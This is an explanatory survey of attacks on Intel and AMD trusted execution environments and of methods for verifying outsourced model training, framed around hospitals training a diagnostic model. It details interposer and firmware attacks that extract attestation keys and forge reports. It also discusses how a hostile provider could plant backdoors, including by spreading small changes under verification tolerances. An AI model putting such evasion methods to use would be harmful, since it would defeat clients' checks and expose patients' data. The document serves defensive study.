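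## Attacks that cross the line around the chip

A hospital that runs its diagnostic model on an Intel processor relies on the chip to encrypt everything it sends to the memory modules. In 2025 researchers published three attacks on that encryption, each using equipment that cost about $1,000 or less. They put an interposer between a memory module and its socket, without opening a chip. An interposer is a small device that records or redirects memory traffic.

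### The makers' weaker adversary

The adversary that Ohrimenko and colleagues defined in 2016 can do this because it may probe any hardware outside the processor chip, but Intel and AMD design their products against an adversary that can't. TEE.fail, the latest of the three attacks, became public in October 2025. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it "does not plan to provide mitigations since physical vector attacks are out of scope". Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement". On the two earlier attacks, Intel had explained that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no protection against tampering or replay, when the attacker has physical access. It therefore declined to issue a CVE, the standard public entry for a security flaw.

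Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, point out that the chips' memory encryption protects against someone who removes a memory module and reads it elsewhere, but not against someone who leaves a device in the socket while the server runs.

Asad and colleagues argue that the 2025 attacks confirm AMD's decision to leave physical attacks out of its threat model. That is fair to AMD, which never promised to protect against them, but it doesn't help a client that distrusts the host.

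### Equal data, equal ciphertext

All three attacks exploit the same design choice. Memory encryption on current server chips is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext for as long as the key stays the same. For a small block of data p at physical address a, the chip computes

c = Enc(K, a, p)

where K is a key that stays inside the chip. Because the address is part of the formula, equal data in two different places looks different. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so an observer can tell when a program writes the same value to the same place twice.

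The SGX that Intel built into its desktop processors, which Ohrimenko and colleagues used, added a value v that changed with every write:

c = Enc(K, a, v, p)

Writing the same data again then gave a new ciphertext. The chip had to keep track of every v and protect that record from tampering, which took time and memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that Intel moved to deterministic encryption to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The server version also dropped the protections against tampering and replay. Sakurai (2026) adds in *TEE Anchor* that Intel has discontinued the desktop version, partly for performance reasons.

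The change undermines the hospitals' data-oblivious k-means program, which rewrites both clusters' totals for every patient so that the addresses reveal nothing. For patient 1, with a reading of 2, the low total goes from 0 to 2 and the high total is rewritten as 0. Both ciphertexts would change on the old SGX, but on a current server chip the high total's ciphertext stays the same, so an observer learns that patient 1 is in the low cluster. Repeating this for the other five patients reveals all six assignments (low, high, high, low, high, high), which the ordinary program leaked through its page accesses. The 2016 proof remains correct, but it covers only addresses. The hospitals could add a fresh random number to each total before writing it, which would hide the repeats but slow the program down.

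Until recently, an attacker often didn't need a device to see the ciphertext, because the hypervisor on AMD servers could read a protected virtual machine's encrypted memory. HyperTheft (2024) used this access to recover a neural network's weights from changes in the ciphertext as the network ran. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, cite a similar attack from 2025, CipherSteal, that targets a network's inputs. In the hospitals' case, these attacks would expose the model and the X-rays. AMD's newer chips offer ciphertext hiding, which keeps the hypervisor from reading the encrypted memory. Asad and colleagues note that the leak remains on older chips and wherever the feature is off. An interposer also gets around ciphertext hiding by reading the ciphertext directly from the connection to the memory module.

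### Three attacks on the memory connection

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory traffic. Some of an enclave's data can take only a few possible values, so an attacker can build a dictionary of ciphertexts and their contents, then look up later ciphertexts in it. Intel confirmed that the attack can expose SGX attestation keys, which sign an enclave's reports. WireTap affects Intel's third-generation Xeon servers, which use DDR4 memory.

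Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with memory traffic. The chip's protections depend on each address always leading to the same place in memory. The attack's interposer behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker can then corrupt encrypted data or replay older versions. According to Intel, this lets the attacker freely read and write protected memory on SGX, including attestation keys. The attack also works against AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory.

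BadRAM, a related attack from 2024, made a memory module report twice its real size so that two addresses pointed to the same location. In response, AMD changed its firmware to check for such duplicates when the server starts and record the check in the attestation report. Battering RAM passes this check because its interposer starts redirecting addresses only afterwards.

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the interposers for these two attacks at $50 to $1,000. KU Leuven says its interposer cost less than 50 euros. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers published everything needed to build the device and confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw. Intel says an optional integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors adds protection against redirected addresses. This mode detects altered data, so it probably does little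 against a device that only reads memory traffic.

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extend WireTap to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. Earlier work estimated that equipment for watching server memory cost about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes about three minutes. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. A technician might struggle to get that without a colleague's help, but the strong adversary has it by definition.

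The most valuable thing they took was an Intel certification key. Intel's attestation relies on small enclaves that Intel wrote, which run on the ordinary processor and keep their working data in ordinary encrypted memory. One of them holds a key that certifies the others for both SGX and TDX. To sign a message with hash h, an enclave picks a secret one-time number k and publishes two numbers, r and s. If d is the private key, all four are related by

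s = (h + r d) / k, so d = (s k − h) / r

where the arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime number. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can therefore work out the private key. The enclave's calculation with k left repeated ciphertexts in memory, and one signature was enough for Chuang and colleagues to recover the key. The machine was fully up to date and had Intel's highest trust status. With the key, they could sign valid SGX or TDX reports for programs running without any protection.

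On AMD's newest server processors, the Zen 5 generation, they extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine. The OpenSSL code was constant-time, meaning it was designed so that its timing would not reveal the key. The attack did not expose AMD's own attestation key, because AMD signs reports in a separate processor on the chip. The hospitals' secrets would be at risk on either make of processor, but TEE.fail lets a provider forge reports only for Intel's enclaves.

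### A GPU report from another machine

The forged CPU reports also undermine GPU protection, even though nobody broke NVIDIA's encryption or firmware. Normally, the client trusts the CPU enclave's check of the GPU because the CPU's report shows that genuine software did the checking. The GPU's report isn't tied to a particular server, so it can't make up for a forged CPU report.

Suppose the hospitals ask for an Intel enclave with a confidential GPU. The provider runs their job on an unprotected server and uses the extracted Intel key to sign a report with the measurement they expect. It also obtains a genuine report from a confidential GPU in another computer and presents it as coming from the GPU doing the work. Both signatures are valid, so the hospitals release their key, and the provider can read the X-rays in ordinary memory.

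Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on an application for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, both built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network. The two applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker could use the stolen keys to run AI workloads this way. Assuming that the provider and Intel do not collude offers little protection here, because the provider no longer needs Intel's help.

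### Attacks through software alone

Interposers require physical access to the server, but other attacks require only control of its software. AMD's threat model includes attackers with that control, so AMD can't dismiss the flaws they exploit as out of scope.

*Fabricked* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) exploits the connections inside AMD's processors. SEV-SNP keeps a table in memory that records who owns each page, and the hardware checks it to keep the hypervisor out of a protected virtual machine. AMD's secure processor, a small separate processor on the chip, fills in this table when the protection starts. In the attack, malicious motherboard firmware misroutes the secure processor's writes so that they never reach the table. The hypervisor can then read and write the protected machine's memory, switch on its debug mode and forge its attestation reports.

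The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the motherboard firmware, which the provider has and which AMD explicitly treats as untrusted. The attack broke the assumption that data from the secure processor always arrives where it should. Schlüter and colleagues reported the flaw in August 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* covered its disclosure in April 2026. The researchers could not run the same analysis on Intel's chips because Intel's method of checking its internal connections is secret. The lack of a comparable published attack on Intel is therefore only weak evidence that its chips are safer.

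Members of the same group then found a second route through the same internal connections. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) tricked the secure processor into changing the chip's internal settings on the hypervisor's behalf. This let them switch off the checks on devices, so that a device controlled by the hypervisor could read and write protected memory. The attack took between 1 and 25 milliseconds, worked every time and needed no prior knowledge of the victim's program. They suggest fixes for the individual causes but think that AMD's design needs deeper changes to prevent similar attacks.

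Shen and Qin extracted the most sensitive secret in an AMD chip, the root of its attestation key. They did this on Milan, the first generation of server chips with SEV-SNP. AMD had designed the key so that a break in old firmware would not endanger newer versions. Leaving out a final step, the chip computes the secret for firmware version v as

secret_v = H^(255−v)(s)

where s is the root secret fixed in the chip, H is a hash function, and H^n means applying it n times. Version 3 therefore gets the root secret hashed 252 times. Hashing that result once more gives the secret for version 2, but nobody can reverse the hash to get the one for version 4. Someone who breaks version 3 can forge reports only for versions 3 and below, and a careful client rejects those.

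Shen and Qin first ran their own code on the secure processor by loading old firmware with a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. This gave them only the secret for that old version. They then found that AMD had blocked software from reading the root secret, s, but not from altering the circuits that store it. They used this to recover s, which lets an attacker forge reports for every version, including ones AMD hasn't released.

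AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes that first step as a legacy attack that is impossible on firmware released since the 2021 fix. But a hostile provider decides which firmware its servers load, so it can load the old version, extract the secret and then reinstall the new one. Nobody can change the start-up code that makes this possible, because AMD built it into the chip. An additional check in the two later generations, Zen 4 and Zen 5, blocks the first step. The hospitals' safest course is to refuse reports from Milan chips.

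| Attack | What the attacker needs | Affected chips | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Interposer on DDR4 | Intel third-generation Xeon | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Interposer on DDR4 | Intel third-generation Xeon; AMD SEV-SNP servers with DDR4 | Out of scope; an optional mode on newer Intel chips helps |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Interposer on DDR5 and control of the operating system | Intel fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Out of scope; Intel says that microcode cannot change the encryption |
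| *Fabricked*, 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and motherboard firmware | AMD EPYC with SEV-SNP | AMD acknowledged the flaw; CVE-2025-54510 |
| *BREAKFAST*, 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | AMD Zen 4 and Zen 5 | AMD issued two CVEs |
| Root secret extraction, 2026 | Control of the host and its firmware storage | AMD Milan | AMD sees no need for action |

Shen and Qin report that AMD has released firmware and microcode updates for software attacks like *Fabricked*. The attestation report includes the new version numbers, so the hospitals can require the updated versions. No such update exists for the interposer attacks. Chuang and colleagues expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future, and say that combining large protected memory with stronger encryption needs more research.

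### A genuine enclave on the wrong machine

An attacker can also send a client to a genuine enclave on the wrong machine. Many services combine attestation with TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted connections, so that the client can check that its connection ends inside an enclave. Sakurai describes a diversion attack, published by Sardar, Moustafa and Aura in 2026, that works when two machines run the same program with the same settings. Their measurements are then identical, and an attacker can redirect the client's connection from one to the other without the client noticing.

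The hospitals' four-step handshake would not prevent this, because it does not verify where the server is. The diversion does little harm if the program is running in an intact enclave, but it becomes dangerous when the second machine is in the attacker's workshop with an interposer attached.

Sardar and other colleagues also found a relay attack in 2026. The attacker opens its own connection to a genuine enclave, reuses the details that link the report to that connection in a second connection to the client, and can then read both. Sakurai argues that this works only if a private key has leaked or the design is weak, such as one that links the report to a random number but not to the enclave's key. The hospitals' handshake should resist the attack because they encrypt their data key with the public key in the report, so the attacker can't decrypt it.

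### Proof of where the machine stands

The main defence against interposers has been to prove that a server is in a guarded data centre, where an outsider could not attach one. There are at least four ways to prove this.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the server | What ties the claim to the server | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | A signing key that AMD derives from a secret assigned to that provider | AMD SEV-SNP |
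| Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner of the server | An identifier in Intel's certificate for the chip | Intel SGX and TDX |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider | A second security chip, or a software version of one | Intel TDX in the prototype |
| *TEE Anchor* | Any organisation that manages servers | The chip's unique identifier | Intel, AMD and Arm |

VLEK replaces the chip's own signing key with one that shows which cloud provider runs the server. The server receives VLEK over a channel that the chip's own key protects, so Shen and Qin say VLEK is only as secure as that key. It therefore adds little protection on a Milan server whose root secret has leaked.

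Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance, which compares two sets of measurements. The enclave's report includes a record of the software that started inside it. A separate security component, the TPM, records much of the same start-up process and signs its record with a key the cloud provider has certified. If an attacker combines the report from its own machine with a signed TPM record from an honest data centre, the two records should disagree.

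The guarantee is weaker when the provider runs the TPM in software, as it does for ordinary virtual machines. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme then depends on the provider's integrity. The scheme can also be slow. Sakurai quotes about 550 milliseconds for a statement from a physical TPM and 300 for a virtual one.

In Sakurai's own scheme, which needs no TPM, the organisation reads the unique identifier of each of its processors and signs a certificate for it. The client checks the enclave's report as usual, then checks that the organisation has signed a certificate for the same identifier. In tests, this added about 5 milliseconds.

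### A stranger posing as the provider

Suppose the hospitals want to use a provider they trust, and a stranger tries to pass off a home server as one of the provider's.

1. The stranger attaches an interposer to the server and extracts its attestation key.
2. The stranger forges a report with the measurement of the hospitals' program. With ordinary attestation, the hospitals would accept it and release their data key.
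3. With *TEE Anchor*, the hospitals also read the chip's identifier and look for the provider's certificate. There is none, so they refuse.
4. The stranger could copy the certificate of one of the provider's real servers, but the identifier in it would not match. Intel's certificate ties the stolen key to the chip it came from, so the stranger can't use the key under another chip's identity.

Proof of location is a real improvement. Chuang and colleagues found several blockchain services that let anyone add a server, wherever it is, if it passes attestation. Requiring proof of location would exclude an attacker working from home. It also helps a client whose supplier rents machines from someone else. If the hospitals send X-rays to a company that claims to run its model at a large cloud provider, they can check that the company isn't running it on a server in its own office.

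An organisation can also withdraw a certificate when it sells a server or discovers a break-in. If a dishonest employee takes a decommissioned server home, the hospitals will reject its reports only after they receive the updated list of withdrawn certificates.

### When the provider is the attacker

Now suppose that the provider itself is hostile, as the 2016 definition assumes.

1. The provider registers its servers honestly. Each certificate is genuine, and each server really does stand in its data centre.
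2. One of its technicians attaches an interposer to a registered server and extracts the attestation key.
3. The provider runs the hospitals' job without protection and forges a report with that server's identifier.
4. The hospitals check the report against Intel's certificate and the identifier against the provider's. Both checks succeed.
5. The hospitals release their data key, and the provider reads the X-rays.

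The hospitals accept a server if

(the maker's signature is valid) and (the chip's identifier is on the provider's list)

The interposer defeats the first condition, and the provider writes the list. All four schemes have this weakness, as VC3's second signature did, because none of them records whether someone has opened the server's case. VLEK uses AMD's signature instead of the provider's, but that signature only confirms which provider runs the server. Confirming the server's location more accurately would not help, since the hospitals already know where it is.

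Rezabek and colleagues' threat model "assumes that the cloud provider's physical infrastructure is trustworthy", and Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. Rezabek and colleagues do assume that the provider's software is hostile, so their scheme still covers an intruder who takes over the hypervisor. But the client has to trust the provider not to attack the hardware.

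They justify this by the provider's reputation, but reputation deters only attacks that someone is likely to detect. An interposer that only listens doesn't change the computation, so in the covert adversary model the detection probability ε is roughly the chance that an employee talks or an inspector finds the device. A provider could also do all its extraction on one server in a locked room and use that server's identity for many clients. Clients might notice that too many jobs shared one chip if they compared their reports, but they ordinarily have no way to do so.

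It might help more if someone other than the provider vouched for the server. Sakurai describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations that keeps a register of processors and their locations. Members can visit a data centre to witness a server's registration or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and adding a server requires a majority vote. A provider would have to deceive or corrupt several organisations to register a server it had already tampered with. But a visit shows only the server's state that day, and the technician could attach the interposer the next morning. After that, protection depends on the tags and how often someone returns to check them.

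## Checking training without trusting the provider's machines

A forged attestation report works because the hospitals check the machine and then trust its work. They could check the work instead, most simply by repeating a random sample of the training steps on their own computers. But many clients lack the computing power, and two computers rarely produce exactly the same numbers. Researchers have proposed four other methods, each of which replaces some or all of the trust in the provider's chips with a different assumption.

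| Method | Provider it answers | What the client assumes instead |
|---|---|---|
| Several providers train the same steps and the client compares the results | One that alters the training | The dishonest providers don't cooperate, and enough of the others are honest |
| The provider records its work and a CPU enclave recomputes random parts of it | One that alters the training or the answers | The CPU enclave is sound, and the tampering touches enough parts for a sample to find it |
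| The provider supplies a mathematical proof that it trained correctly | One that alters the training | Certain mathematical problems are hard |
| The provider trains on encrypted data | One that only wants to read the data | The provider follows the agreed procedure |

Only the last method hides the X-rays from the provider. The other three suit a client that fears a corrupted model more than exposed data.

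### Training the same steps at several providers

Jia and colleagues designed their defence, RTTD, for clients with almost no computing power of their own. The client divides the training run into sub-runs of k steps, has a primary provider carry out all of them, and downloads the weights after each one. For m sub-runs that the primary provider cannot predict, the client also sends the same starting weights, data and settings to n − 1 other providers, which gives it n versions of each of those sub-runs.

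Honest versions differ a little because training shuffles the data at random and machines round numbers differently. A backdoored version should differ more because it has also had to learn a second task. RTTD measures the difference in the models' behaviour with a method called Zest. Zest hides random parts of each image in a reference set and records how the model's answers change, then estimates how much each part affects those answers. Together, these estimates form the model's signature, and the distance between two models is the distance between their signatures.

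Suppose the client uses 16 providers and believes that at least eight are honest. The 16 models form 120 pairs, at least 28 of which consist of two honest models. Honest models resemble one another, so the distances between them should be similar. The client sorts all 120 distances and finds the 28 consecutive distances with the smallest variance. It then takes the seven distances between the primary provider and other providers that best fit this group, and compares them with the 28 using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test estimates how often two samples from the same source would differ this much. If the estimate is below 1 percent, the client concludes that the primary provider cheated.

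Jia and colleagues ran 15 experiments, each with eight honest and eight malicious providers, and each malicious provider planted a different backdoor. The test classified 239 of the 240 providers correctly. They describe the resulting 99.6 percent as the share of malicious providers identified, but their detailed results show that the test flagged every malicious provider and one honest one. They also tried a provider that knew about the method and trained a clean model alongside its backdoored one, pulling the backdoored model towards the clean one. This provider could not bring the distances into the honest range, even when it knew which reference images the client would use. When the client compared raw weights instead of behaviour, a provider could escape detection just by using a smaller step size.

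The test needed at least six honest providers to be right more than 95 percent of the time, and few clients would hire that many. A client with three providers can instead send each one the same job five times and treat the 15 results as if they came from 15 providers. In the experiment, one of the three providers was malicious and returned the same backdoored model all five times, but the ten honest results outnumbered those five and the method still identified it. If two of the three had planted the same backdoor, the client might have blamed the honest one.

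The extra work comes to

m × k × (n − 1) training steps

and the chance of covering one altered step, out of T in the whole run, is mk/T. One of the experimental runs had 45 sub-runs of 2,000 steps. Repeating nine of them at two other providers would add 36,000 steps, or 40 percent, and would cover a single altered step 20 percent of the time. Sending those nine sub-runs five times to each of three providers would add 280 percent. Jia and colleagues point out that a model tends to forget a backdoor planted in a single step, which is true of many backdoors but not of those designed to persist.

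Amazon, Microsoft and Google seem unlikely to agree to plant the same backdoor, though a single American government order could reach all three. Every additional provider also receives a copy of the patients' records, which is a bigger problem for the hospitals. The method works only for classifiers, because Zest compares labels, and Jia and colleagues know of no suitable distance for models that generate text.

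### Recording the work and checking parts of it later

AFTune, a system by Jin and colleagues, covers managed fine-tuning of language models, where the client never sees the weights and so can't compare models or recompute anything itself.

1. The provider publishes a hash of its base model before it signs any contract, and the client hashes its own training examples.
2. The provider trains on ordinary GPUs and treats the work as a grid of blocks, for example four of the model's layers over eight training steps. It saves the numbers that cross the edges of each block. These are the intermediate results passing up through the layers, the gradients passing back down, and the weights at the beginning and end.
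3. The provider sends the client a hash of everything it saved, which commits it to those numbers.
4. After training, the client picks blocks at random. An enclave on the provider's CPU loads the saved numbers for each one, checks them against the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results.

The provider computes the hashes itself, so it could commit to false numbers. But each block's output is the next block's input, so a false number passed between blocks makes the calculation wrong in at least one of them. The chain starts from the published base model and the client's own examples, which the provider can't change afterwards.

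With blocks of four layers and eight steps, recording slowed training by 21 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 17 percent for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Llama slowdown rose to 33 percent with AdamW, a common training method that keeps extra numbers for every weight. The provider had to store 146 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 examples, so three passes over 100,000 examples would require about 21 terabytes. Checking one block took 48 seconds, but several enclaves can check different blocks at once.

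The provider can record its answers to users in the same way. Recording delayed the two language models' answers by 4 to 15 percent, and checking part of one answer took 6 to 27 seconds. A client could therefore also catch a provider that trained the right model and then served a different one.

### How much a sample of checks can catch

If the provider alters a fraction f of the blocks and the client checks q blocks at random, the client finds at least one altered block with probability

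P = 1 − (1 − f)^q

If the provider alters 1 percent of the blocks, 300 checks catch it about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). At 48 seconds each, the checks take about four hours on one enclave. If the provider alters one block in 10,000, the same 300 checks catch it about 3 percent of the time (1 − 0.9999^300 ≈ 0.03). To be 95 percent sure of finding one altered block in a run of 10,000, the client would have to check 9,500 blocks, which would take more than five days.

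The chance that a sample catches an attack therefore depends on how many blocks the attack has to falsify. A provider that skips half the training steps falsifies half the blocks, and Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5 percent of all blocks would expose it 99.3 percent of the time. Doctoring training examples falsifies fewer blocks, because the provider can do the rest of the calculation honestly on the wrong data. If a tenth of the examples are doctored, checking 20 percent of all blocks would catch the provider only 36 percent of the time. But the doctored examples have to enter through the first layers, and the client already has the hashes of the genuine examples. Checking 10 percent of the input blocks in those layers would catch the provider 98 percent of the time.

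A backdoor can also be far more concentrated than that. Two known attacks, BadEdit and Concept-ROT, write the backdoor directly into the weights of a trained model. In Jin and colleagues' test, each attack changed only four layers, which fell within two blocks. Checking those blocks made the changes obvious, but the client's checks have to include one of them. With blocks of two layers and eight steps, the client who paid for three passes over 100,000 examples would have roughly 37,500 blocks, and 300 random checks would include one of the two altered blocks about 1.6 percent of the time.

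The provider would probably make such an edit near the end of the run, since later training might weaken it. The client could therefore check every block from the last few steps, in addition to a random sample. If the provider edited the model after the last step, it would be serving weights that don't match the recorded ones, so checks on its answers could expose the edit. A provider that edits the model earlier still has a good chance of succeeding if its backdoor survives the rest of the training, as some do. Jin and colleagues expect fear for its reputation to deter the provider, but that would do little to stop a rogue employee.

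AFTune also needs a sound CPU enclave, and its threat model excludes attacks on enclaves. A provider that has extracted an Intel certification key with an interposer could run a fake auditor that approves every block. Because the hospitals own their model, they could instead download the recorded blocks they selected and recompute them on their own computer, which wouldn't have to hold the whole model. They could then detect tampering without trusting any of the provider's chips. A client fine-tuning someone else's secret model can't do this.

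### Honest computers that disagree

These comparisons are harder because two honest computers often get different results from the same calculation, due to rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU adds up thousands of products in parallel, and the order of the additions depends on the chip and its software.

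Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, measured how much the results differed when a GPU and a CPU enclave ran the same training step. The difference was tiny on most steps but about ten times larger on a few. A verifier with a tight tolerance would therefore reject every honest run, while one loose enough to accept the worst honest steps would let a dishonest GPU deviate by that much on every step.

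Jin and colleagues tested whether a provider could hide an attack within the tolerance. When a model answers questions in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves time and memory, the differences between honest runs are sometimes as large as the changes needed to alter an answer. Using 32-bit numbers shrank the honest differences by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, leaving a clear gap between the two. They also found that planting a backdoor during training requires changing the weights by orders of magnitude more than the honest differences in a block, even in bfloat16.

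That comparison is between the whole change and the error in a single block. Ge and colleagues point out that small deviations add up if nobody tracks them. A provider might therefore spread a backdoor over thousands of blocks, keeping each change within the tolerance. AFTune checks each block separately, so even a client who recomputed every block might miss the backdoor. It is unclear whether this attack would work in practice, because honest training between the changes might undo them.

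### A CPU enclave that supervises an untrusted GPU

Ge and colleagues built a running count of deviations into a system for differentially private training. They consider a company that trains a model on people's data and promises a regulator that no single record will affect the result much. The company runs the GPUs, so it is in the same position as a hostile provider. At each step, the training program computes a gradient g_i for each example, shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, and adds random noise z:

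θ ← θ − (η/B) (Σ clip(g_i) + z)

Here B is the batch size, and the noise has a standard deviation proportional to C. The limit keeps any one person's influence small, and the noise hides what remains. But noise makes the model less accurate, so the company has a reason to leave it out.

In this design, a CPU enclave keeps the official copy of the weights, generates the noise and makes every update. The GPU does the heavy work of computing, clipping and averaging the gradients. After the GPU commits to its average for a step, the enclave randomly decides whether to recompute it, with probability p. If the provider cheats on M steps, the enclave catches at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M. At p = 0.1, that is about 65 percent for 10 steps and 99.5 percent for 50.

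When the enclave checks a step, it adds any small difference to a running total and stops the training if the total exceeds a limit. If the difference is unusually large, the enclave repeats the calculation with 64-bit numbers, then either rejects the step or accepts the difference as rounding error. It allows only a fixed number of these exceptions. For the GPT-2 models tested, these checks limit the undetected deviation over a whole run to the equivalent of about 9.5 fully falsified steps, with 95 percent confidence. The limits must be set separately for each combination of GPU and enclave.

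The supervised training took 4.4 to 14.9 percent longer than ordinary differentially private training on language models. Running everything inside the CPU enclave slowed training by a factor of 8 to 9.2. The system also works with older GPUs that have no confidential mode. The language models, RoBERTa-large and GPT-2-medium, were small by current standards, and the researchers trained only small adapters for them.

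A company that cheats on only a few steps may escape detection. Ge and colleagues tested three ways of using up to 50 such steps to make the model more accurate. The gain was less than one point on every task but one, where it was about 2.3 points, and tests for whether a record was in the training data showed no measurable extra leakage. Their worst-case analysis is much less reassuring. A company that aimed its bad steps at one person could weaken that person's privacy guarantee by a factor of roughly

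2N √(M/T)

where N is the number of records and T the number of steps. They say that this can reach the hundreds, but with 10,000 records and 1 percent of the steps falsified, the formula gives 2,000. They reply that such an attack wouldn't improve the model, so a company seeking accuracy would have no reason to carry it out. This is reasonable for that company, but it says little about a provider that wants to expose a patient or plant a backdoor.

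With this design, the hospitals would have to trust only the CPU, instead of both the CPU and the GPU, for the training to be correct. They would still have to trust the GPU with patients' privacy. It processes readable X-rays and has access to the noise, so the noise protects patients from people who see the finished model but not from the provider.

### Proofs in place of a trusted chip

Jia had earlier worked on *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which gives trainers a way to show, without an enclave, that they did the training. The trainer logs saved weights and the data used between them. A verifier repeats some stretches of the training and accepts the log if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. The method was meant to make faking a log take at least as much computation as training the model.

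Other researchers soon found ways to fake proofs with less computation. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes an attacker who modifies the training data so that when the verifier repeats the training steps, the results are close to saved weights the attacker invented. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes logs that pass verification despite containing updates that honest training could not produce. If a verifier repeats only the largest updates to save work, an attacker can compute those honestly and invent the rest.

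*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) aims only to make cheating unprofitable, a weaker goal. It treats the trainer as a rational miner, someone paid for doing useful computing work. This resembles the reasoning behind the covert-adversary model, and it offers as little protection against intruders and governments.

A zero-knowledge proof gives a much stronger guarantee. It is a short file that lets anyone check that a computation was correct without seeing the secret numbers involved. The prover commits to the data and the weights, then expresses the additions and multiplications of training as equations and proves that they all hold. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the training. The calculation uses whole numbers or fixed-point numbers with exact rounding rules, so the verifier doesn't have to allow a margin of error that a cheating provider could exploit.

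The difficulty is the time it takes to produce the proof. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it runs for a long time, uses random numbers, and builds every step on the one before. Ge and colleagues put the overhead of proving differentially private training at more than 1,000 times, even for models of about 10 million parameters. At that rate, an hour of training would take about six weeks. Jin and colleagues report that proving one token of an answer from a 13-billion-parameter model has taken up to 15 minutes.

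Proving that fine-tuning was done correctly takes less computation if the provider trains only a small adapter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds of proving per step for a small adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size. Proving 10,000 steps with the smaller one would take almost two days on one machine. A laptop can then check the combined proof, which is about 4 megabytes, in 132 milliseconds.

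*zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates proving times for models of up to 13 billion parameters, the largest scale of any work of this kind discussed here. The researchers timed each type of operation separately, on made-up numbers and with one sequence of 512 tokens at a time, then added up the times for a model of each size. Nobody trained a 13-billion-parameter model and proved the training. They also saw slowdowns of up to 70 times when other users were active on the same hardware, which is common on rented machines.

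If proofs took little enough computation, they could protect against a provider that controls every chip in the building, including the inside of the processor. In ZkAudit, a system the survey describes, the trainer proves that a committed set of weights came from a committed set of data, and can answer later questions about either one with a new proof. The hospitals could use this to ask whether the provider had trained on any images besides theirs. They would still have to supply the random numbers themselves, to rule out a backdoor hidden in the randomness.

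### Training on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption addresses the remaining problem, which is that the provider can read the data. *SILENZIO* (Sander and Eisenbarth, 2025) describes a system in which the client encrypts its data and the initial weights, sends them to the provider once, and can then go offline. The provider trains on the encrypted numbers and returns encrypted weights. The decryption key never leaves the client, so an interposer or an opened chip would reveal nothing useful.

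Sander and Eisenbarth tested four tiny models, with between 144 and 1,080 parameters, on small tables of medical and chemical measurements. For the largest, a breast cancer model, a single batch of 32 patients took 41,662 seconds, or about 11.6 hours. They multiplied this by the number of batches needed to reach the best accuracy, for a total of about 185 hours. The other three models would take between 19 and 47 hours. A first layer of only eight neurons for 224 by 224 X-rays would have about 400,000 weights, roughly 370 times as many as their largest model.

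To reach even these speeds, SILENZIO keeps every encrypted number within 8 bits and approximates some of the arithmetic. Compared with ordinary training, its accuracy was the same on two tasks, better on one (83.3 percent against 77.8) and worse on one (70.1 against 74.0). The researchers measured accuracy with an unencrypted copy of the program that makes the same approximations, after checking that the encrypted version gave matching results for a batch. They ran the encrypted version on CPUs because their code would not yet compile for GPUs, so it could become faster, though probably not enough to train models of useful size soon.

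The threat model is also weaker than one might expect from a system that needs no enclave. Sander and Eisenbarth assume an honest-but-curious provider and include no way to detect one that deviates from the procedure. The provider could skip most of the training or use fewer examples, and the hospitals would decrypt a poor model without knowing why. Sander and Eisenbarth also warn the client not to share decrypted results with outsiders, because those results could leak the secret key. That would be awkward for three hospitals, since whoever holds the key can decrypt all the records. They would have to choose one hospital to hold it or use a more complicated scheme with several keys.

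Sander and Eisenbarth know of no system for training on encrypted data with a single server that withstands a malicious provider. DataSeal can verify encrypted computations, and its developers demonstrated it on inference with a trained model. Extending it to training would add verification work to a process that already takes days for a model with a thousand parameters.
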